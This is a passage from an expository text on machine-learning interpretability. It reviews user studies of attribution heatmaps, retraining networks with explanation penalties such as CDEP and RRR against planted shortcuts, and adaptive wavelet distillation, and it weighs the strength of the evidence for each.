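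These two gains were the only significant results among 20 comparisons, and about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation worked. The round with explanations always came second, so practice could account for some of the improvement. But the changes on film reviews were small for every method, which suggests that practice alone didn't help much.

One film review shows how an attribution can be accurate and still not help people predict a model's output. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" changed the prediction to negative. LIME had given all three original words scores smaller than 0.04, so students had no reason to expect a change. Hase and Bansal suggest that LIME missed features the prediction depended on. Its scores may instead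 have been right about the effect of removing "human", which is different from the effect of adding "devoid".

Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. LIME had the highest average rating on film reviews, 4.78, although it hardly helped there. On those reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. Ratings and correct answers may still have a small relationship, but asking people to rate an explanation is no substitute for testing them. The same applies to the trust ranking for ACD.

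### Heatmaps compared with example images

In a larger study, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, showed 320 members of the public a photograph with a network's label and its confidence. Participants had to decide whether the label was right. Most of them also saw one of four visual aids:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
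- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that give the predicted class the highest score;
- a heatmap from a separate network that marks the most noticeable object and ignores the classifier;
- the three most similar training images from the class the network had named.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet accuracy | Dog-breed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
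| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The object heatmap can be faithful to the classifier only by accident, yet on ImageNet people did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM, which had passed the weight-randomization test. They did significantly better with example images than with either. For dog breeds, people did significantly worse with example images or extremal perturbation than with the confidence score alone. The examples often showed a breed almost identical to the right one.

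Heatmaps seem more helpful on a more ordinary mix of images. Nguyen and colleagues found that people generally accepted the network's label more often when they saw an explanation, except with the object heatmap. The network was wrong about two thirds of the images in this study, including some that the researchers had altered to fool it, so someone who accepted every label would be right only a third of the time. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, that person would be right about 73% of the time.

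The researchers therefore reweighted the unaltered photographs to match how often each kind occurs. On ImageNet, people were up to 88.8% accurate with heatmaps and 84.8% accurate with only the confidence score. Software that accepted or rejected labels by confidence was right 80.8% of the time. Even here, people shown the object heatmap were among those who beat the software. For dog breeds, only people shown example images beat the software, by 82.9% to 81.1%. On the altered dog pictures, both heatmaps and examples tended to make people accept the network's mistakes.

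They also repeated the ImageNet experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers. Those shown example images got 138 of 180 answers right (77%), and those shown Grad-CAM got 102 of 150 right (68%). The difference is in the same direction as before, but a gap this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if all the answers were independent.

Automatic scores were poor at predicting which heatmaps would help people. Nguyen and colleagues measured how well each heatmap matched a hand-drawn box around the object, and correlated this with the accuracy of the people who saw the heatmap. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. For extremal perturbation on both datasets, and for Grad-CAM on the dog dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

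The true relationship may be somewhat stronger than measured, because some images had only two viewers per heatmap, which makes the accuracy figure for each image very noisy. The researchers also used only images that the network had labelled correctly, so "accuracy" means how often people accepted the label. The results can't be used to judge deletion tests, because all three automatic scores measured overlap with the box.

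### Doctors using heatmaps

Clinicians often like heatmaps. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports generally favorable ratings for understandability and trust. Attribution methods appeared in 37 (72.5%) of the studies it covers. The evidence that these methods improve diagnosis is weaker.

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without help and then again with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the heatmaps themselves, rather than from seeing the same scans twice or learning where the AI had found something suspicious.

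A study of 35 neurosurgeons, which the review rates as having a low risk of bias, did separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the AI's answer. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. According to the review, the heatmaps added no accuracy beyond the prediction itself, and when explanations led surgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time. If every change turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, a net gain of 0.8 points would mean that the heatmaps changed only about two decisions in a hundred. Both the benefit and the harm from misplaced reliance would then be small on average.

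Heatmaps may help more when they point to something a doctor can check. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* compared clinicians who saw only an AI's diagnosis of a genetic syndrome with others who also saw explanations. For one patient with Noonan syndrome, whom the AI diagnosed correctly, the group with explanations improved more and was more confident. A medical expert said the heatmap drew attention to the downward slant of the eyes, a classic sign of the syndrome. The researchers picked this image because the two groups differed so much on it, so it isn't evidence of a general benefit. But it suggests that a heatmap might help even if it doesn't faithfully show what the network used, because a clinician can confirm the slant by looking at the patient's face.

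## Retraining or replacing a model using its attributions

Besides helping a doctor decide whether to accept a single prediction, a heatmap can help an engineer change the model, and the effect of that change is a further test of the heatmap. Suppose a heatmap indicates that the pneumonia network relies on the printed code. Training the network to ignore the code should change its predictions on X-rays where the code is missing or misleading if the heatmap is right, and should have little effect if it is wrong.

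A master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), makes this argument for gradients and demonstrates it on small colour images in two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels are the same colour, and the three pixels in the middle of the top row are all different colours. Images in the other class meet neither condition, so a network could use either rule. The networks consistently learned the corner rule, and both gradients and LIME highlighted the corners. When training also penalized large gradients at the corners, the network switched to the top-row rule. Marking the corners in only 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, was enough to cause the switch, as long as every training batch included some of those images. When both rules were penalized, the network did no better than guessing, although the penalty was then so strong that this accuracy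 may be misleading. These results are what we would expect if the gradients correctly showed which pixels the network used.

Retraining can also mislead. Accuracy may improve even if the attribution was wrong, because penalizing gradients everywhere can help a network generalize. A correct attribution may also bring no improvement, because the data may contain nothing better to learn. The thesis recounts the case of a model that learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, because the hospital had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Forcing asthma's score to zero would make the model ignore asthma, so it would still underestimate these patients' risk without that care.

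### Adding attributions to the training loss

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, apply the idea to contextual decomposition (CD). They call their method contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). The user marks groups of features and says what CD score each should have, which is usually zero. Training then minimizes

$$\sum_i -\log p_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_S \left\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \right\rVert_1.$$

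Here $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label of example $i$. $\beta(x_{i,S})$ contains the CD scores of group $S$, one for each class, and $e_{i,S}$ contains the scores the user wants. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a network is 90% confident in a correct label, but a group that should score zero has a CD score of 2 for one class. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is $0.105 + 0.2 = 0.305$. A network that is only 80% confident but gives the group a score of zero has a loss of 0.223, so training favours the second network. (Rieger and colleagues also rescale the CD scores with a softmax, which this example leaves out.)

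An older method, RRR (for "right for the right reasons"), penalizes squared gradients instead. This requires computing the gradient of a gradient, whereas CD scores come from a single forward pass through the network. In the chapter, Singh and colleagues describe CDEP as often orders of magnitude faster and more memory-efficient than gradient-based methods. But in the one comparison where Rieger and colleagues give times for both, CDEP was slower (17.1 seconds per pass through the training data, versus 11.2 for RRR) and used more memory. CDEP seems to have the advantage mainly when engineers freeze a network's early layers and retrain only the last few.

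### Planted shortcuts

Rieger and colleagues planted shortcuts in handwritten digits and film reviews, then tested the networks on data where the shortcut was absent or misleading.

| Planted shortcut | Accuracy without a penalty | Accuracy with CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the digit (ColorMNIST) | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| Grey patch in a corner of the image | 60.1% | 97.2% |
| The word "text" or "video" in every review | 56.6% | 75.4% |
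| "The" only in one class, "a" only in the other | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "He" only in one class, "she" only in the other | 64.2% | 78.0% |

In ColorMNIST, each of the ten digits has its own colour in the training images, and the colours are inverted in the test images. The ordinary network scored much lower than the 10% expected from guessing because it classified the digits by colour. Rieger and colleagues penalized the CD scores of single pixels because one pixel can show a colour but not a shape.

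The network could have gone from 0.2% to 10% accuracy just by ignoring colour, without learning anything else. The remaining 21 points of the gain show that it used shape. But with CDEP it still got more than two thirds of the test images wrong, and shape makes much higher accuracy possible, since the good digit network in the ACD experiment was 97.7% accurate on ordinary digits. Rieger and colleagues accept that CDEP only partly redirected the network, and that converting the images to a single colour channel would easily solve the task.

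The ColorMNIST result is more impressive as a test of CD than as a repair. RRR left accuracy at 0.2%. Expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients, reached 10%, but only by making the network predict the same class for every image. These methods probably failed because a pixel's gradient includes its joint effect with its neighbours, so penalizing the gradient suppresses shape along with colour. CD tries to keep those joint effects out of a single pixel's score, and doing so made a measurable difference here.

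The grey patch is an easier shortcut because it doesn't overlap with the digit. RRR reached 99.0% and expected gradients 97.8%, so this task gives no reason to prefer CD.

The obvious alternative for the reviews is to delete the offending words before training. CDEP's 75.4% also leaves room for improvement, since the LSTM in the original tests of CD correctly classified 87.2% of ordinary reviews from the same collection. The comparison is only rough because the two LSTMs had different designs.

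### Skin lesions with coloured patches

In one collection of skin photographs, about half the images of benign lesions contain a brightly coloured patch, but none of the images of cancer do. Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 of these photographs, of which 2,282 showed malignant lesions. They located the patches automatically by colour, used CDEP to train an image network to give the patches no importance, and averaged the results over three runs.

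Singh and colleagues report in the chapter that on test images without patches, CDEP raised the AUC from 0.93 to 0.95 and the F1 score from 0.67 to 0.73. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a random malignant lesion a higher risk than a random benign one, so the share of such pairs in the wrong order fell from 7% to 5%. That would be a moderate but useful improvement. The F1 score combines the share of cancers the network detects with the share of its cancer predictions that are correct.

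Rieger and colleagues showed the same F1 scores in their conference slides, but the October 2020 version of their paper has lower ones, and it isn't clear why. The paper also includes a network trained without any of the patched images, a comparison that the chapter leaves out.

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
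| Patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Leaving out the patched images achieves about half of CDEP's gain in AUC and three fifths of its gain in F1, even though it discards about half of the benign examples. CDEP leads by 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1. The standard deviations across runs reached about 0.006 and 0.012, so three runs are barely enough to establish a difference this small.

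Rieger and colleagues might also have closed the gap by painting over the patches with the colour of the surrounding skin, or by pasting copies onto malignant lesions so that a patch no longer predicted anything. They write that altering the training data is often infeasible, because it takes too much computing or because suitable data are hard to construct, but they had already located the patches. The poor result for RRR is not a fair test either, because memory limits forced them to use small batches and a very low learning rate, and they couldn't search widely for better settings.

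They take the improvement on the full test set as evidence that the CDEP network generalizes better to all examples. But the figures are weak evidence about whether it ignores patches. If half of the benign test images have patches, the AUC for all images is the average of the AUCs for benign lesions with and without patches. For the ordinary network, $(0.87 + a)/2 = 0.93$ gives $a = 0.99$ for the patched lesions. The same calculation gives 0.99 for CDEP and 0.98 for the network trained without patches. All three networks ranked patched lesions below nearly every cancer, so a network can do well on them without having learned the shortcut.

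The dangerous case would be a cancer with a patch beside it, which the ordinary network might classify as benign. The collection contains no such images, but researchers could make some by pasting patches into images of malignant lesions. If CDEP worked, the pasted patch should lower the ordinary network's estimate of the risk and hardly affect the CDEP network's. Rieger and colleagues instead compared Grad-CAM heatmaps, in which the patches had less importance after CDEP. They sensibly used a different attribution method from the one they had penalized, but the pasting test would have directly measured the patches' effect on the predictions.

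CDEP also removes only shortcuts that someone has noticed. Rieger and colleagues found that networks trained with and without CDEP both used rulers, which doctors often place next to lesions they believe are cancerous. By a rough count, 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones contained some kind of measure. About 23% of the images with a ruler would then be malignant, compared with 11% of the whole collection.

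The automatic search for patches looked for regions whose colour differed from typical white skin. On a patient with darker skin, this rule could mark healthy skin, or the lesion itself, as a patch and train the network to ignore it. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased target explanations will produce a wrong and biased model.

### When zero is the wrong target

Rieger and colleagues also used CDEP to raise a feature's importance. They trained networks to predict which defendants would reoffend, and compared how often the networks mislabelled those who did not reoffend.

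| Network | Accuracy | Wrongly labelled, black defendants | Wrongly labelled, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.8% | 47% | 22% |
| Race removed from the data | 68.5% | 44% | 23% |
| CDEP, with race made more important | 68.8% | 39% | 20% |

In this example, the network that relied more on race was the more equal one, though an auditor who saw a high score for race might demand that engineers reduce it to zero. Rieger and colleagues wanted this network to learn how the meaning of other features, such as age, depends on race. Race would then act partly as a suppressor variable.

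The evidence for this is limited. CDEP's network still wrongly labelled black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. For black defendants, it improved on simply removing race by 5 percentage points, which is not much larger than the variation between the five runs.

### Removing the score but keeping the shortcut

A network could meet CDEP's target without giving up the shortcut. Suppose it computes the risk of cancer as

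$$f = \text{ReLU}(c - p),$$

where $c = 1$ comes from the lesion, and $p$ is 2 if the image has a patch and 0 otherwise. The risk is 1 without a patch and 0 with one, so the patch completely hides the cancer. But the patch's CD score is $\text{ReLU}(-2) = 0$, exactly as the user asked. Its gradient is also zero, because the unit is switched off, so RRR wouldn't detect the problem either. CD assigns the whole effect to the interaction between the patch and the lesion, which a penalty on the patch's own score doesn't reach. CDEP can penalize interactions as well, but the user has to think of doing so.

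Training can change a network's attributions while barely changing its predictions, so retraining should be judged by accuracy on shifted data, where the shortcut is missing or points to the wrong label. A network that still relies on the shortcut will fail there. ColorMNIST includes such a test. The skin experiment includes only a partial one, because its test images include lesions without patches but no cancers with patches.

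Engineers also need shifted data to choose the penalty weight $\lambda$, for which Rieger and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 10,000 across their tasks. If the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, a network that uses the shortcut will usually score best, and the engineer will choose too weak a penalty. The final test requires a separate set of shifted data, because the engineer has already used the first set to choose $\lambda$.

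### Distilling a network into a wavelet

Ha and colleagues use attributions to replace a network with a simpler model. Their method, adaptive wavelet distillation (AWD), is designed for signals and images. A wavelet is a short pattern that rises and falls. A wavelet transform stretches the pattern to several widths and measures how strongly each version appears at each position in the signal. These measurements are called coefficients. AWD learns a wavelet shape to suit a particular trained network, instead of using a standard wavelet with a fixed shape.

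The shape depends on two short lists of numbers. The lowpass filter $h$ averages neighbouring values, and the highpass filter $g$, which is calculated from $h$, takes differences between them. AWD adjusts the filters to minimize the sum of three terms:

- The reconstruction loss is $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2$, where $\hat{x}_i$ is the signal rebuilt from its coefficients and $m$ is the number of signals. It keeps the transform from losing information.
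- The wavelet loss penalizes filters that break the rules for a valid wavelet. For example, the numbers in $h$ must add up to $\sqrt{2}$ and those in $g$ to zero. This term also adds $\lambda$ times the absolute size of the coefficients $\Psi x_i$, which favours wavelets that describe a signal with a few large coefficients.
- The interpretation loss is $\gamma \sum_i \lVert \text{TRIM}_f(\Psi x_i) \rVert_1$, the total absolute size of the attributions that TRIM gives the coefficients for the network $f$. It favours wavelets in which a few coefficients account for the network's predictions, and $\gamma$ sets its weight.

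The simplest wavelet has $h = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $g = (0.71, -0.71)$. For the two-pixel model $f = x_1 - x_2$, the gradients for the pixels are 1 and −1, and their absolute values sum to 2. In wavelet coefficients, the same model is 1.41 times the difference coefficient, so the gradients are 0 and 1.41. Their sum is only 1.41, so the interpretation loss is lower for the wavelet than for the separate pixels.

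The attributions in this term are plain gradients. Singh and colleagues present AWD alongside CD in the chapter, but the tests in which CD found a planted frequency or detected negation aren't evidence that AWD's attributions can be trusted. Gradients can be close to zero where a network's output has levelled off, so AWD could overlook a coefficient the network depends on. Ha and colleagues suggest trying CD or SHAP instead, but warn that the method must be efficient to optimize. Even plain gradients require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large network.

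AWD also doesn't require the new model to match the network's predictions. Once they have the wavelet, Ha and colleagues fit a simple model to the real outcomes. A good result shows that the attributions pointed to useful features of the data, but the simple model may not work the way the network does.

### Recovering a known wavelet

Ha and colleagues first tested AWD on simulated data in which the outcome depended on a few coefficients of a standard wavelet, DB5, plus a little noise. They trained a three-layer network on the data and started AWD from three different filters. All three learned wavelets moved much closer to DB5, and two were nearly identical to it.

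This evidence is weaker than it appears because Ha and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to minimize the distance from the true wavelet, which nobody would know in a real application. One of the two most successful starting filters was also DB5 with added noise. The experiment shows that AWD can find the right wavelet with suitable settings, but not that a user could find those settings. A better test would choose them by predictive accuracy, as Ha and colleagues did on real data, before comparing the result with DB5.

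Starting from a completely random filter can make AWD's predictive performance unstable. Ha and colleagues recommend starting from a known wavelet, or leaving out the interpretation loss for the first few steps.

### Clathrin traces

On real data, Ha and colleagues distilled the LSTM that uses clathrin traces to predict auxilin brightness, a sign of successful endocytosis. They kept the six largest coefficients at each of five scales and fitted a linear model to these 30 numbers. The last column of the table shows how much each model reduces the typical error compared with predicting the average for every trace.

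| Model | $R^2$ | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wavelet (DB5) | 0.197 | 10% |
| Learned wavelet without the interpretation loss | 0.231 | 12% |
| LSTM | 0.237 | 13% |
| AWD | 0.262 | 14% |

AWD did best, and it runs more than 200 times as fast as the LSTM. The version without the interpretation loss differs from AWD only in not using the network's attributions, so it is the most informative comparison. By that comparison, about half of AWD's improvement over the standard wavelet came from the attributions and the rest from fitting the wavelet to the traces.

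All four models explain very little, however. AWD leaves about 74% of the variation unexplained, and its typical error is only slightly smaller than the LSTM's. Its $R^2$ varied by just 0.001 between random seeds, but that doesn't include the luck of which 1,005 traces were in the test set. With so few traces, chance could easily move any one of these $R^2$ values by about 0.02. (Differences between the models should be somewhat more reliable, since all of them used the same traces.)

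AWD also needed fewer coefficients than the standard wavelet, DB5. About 57% of AWD's coefficients were above a small threshold in both size and attribution, compared with 70% for DB5. AWD's training directly penalizes large coefficients and large attributions, so this isn't independent evidence that it worked.

Ha and colleagues interpret the learned wavelet as detecting a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop, which matches the assembly of a pit and the later removal of its coat. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because the numbers in $g$ must add up to zero, so any valid wavelet ignores a constant signal and responds to changes.

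### Peaks in lensing maps

The lensing results are stronger. Ha and colleagues distilled the ResNet-18 that predicts the density of matter, $\Omega_m$, from simulated maps. They used the learned filters to find bright peaks in each map and predicted $\Omega_m$ from the peaks. They compared these predictions with the network's and with those from the same procedure using other filters, including the Roberts cross and Laplace filters from earlier work on peak counting.

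| Method | Typical error in $\Omega_m$ |
|---|---|
| Peak counting with AWD | 0.0103 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0116 |
| Peak counting with the Roberts cross | 0.0126 |
| Peak counting with a learned wavelet, no interpretation loss | 0.0135 |
| Peak counting with a Laplace filter | 0.0137 |
| Peak counting with a standard wavelet (DB5) | 0.0157 |

AWD's error was 11% lower than the network's, so it explained about 94% of the variation instead of 92%. Without the interpretation loss, the learned wavelet did worse than the Roberts cross, an ordinary filter not fitted to the maps. Adding the interpretation loss cut the error by about a quarter, which is the best evidence in the study that gradients contained useful information.

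The comparison covers only one network and doesn't include the power spectrum. If a peak counter whose filter has ten learned numbers can beat ResNet-18, the network can't have extracted everything useful from the maps, and a better network might have beaten the peak counter. The margins of error come from resampling the test maps, so they don't show how much the results would change if Ha and colleagues trained everything again.

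The peak counter is much easier to inspect than the network, but its filters are 3 pixels (2.4 arcminutes) wide, close to the scale where TRIM's scores peaked. Like the network, it could therefore be relying on an artifact of limited resolution, so it needs the same tests.

For both the traces and the maps, a useful control would be to distil a network with scrambled weights, or one trained on shuffled outcomes. If the resulting wavelet predicted just as well, the improvement would have come from the extra penalty rather than from what the original network had learned.
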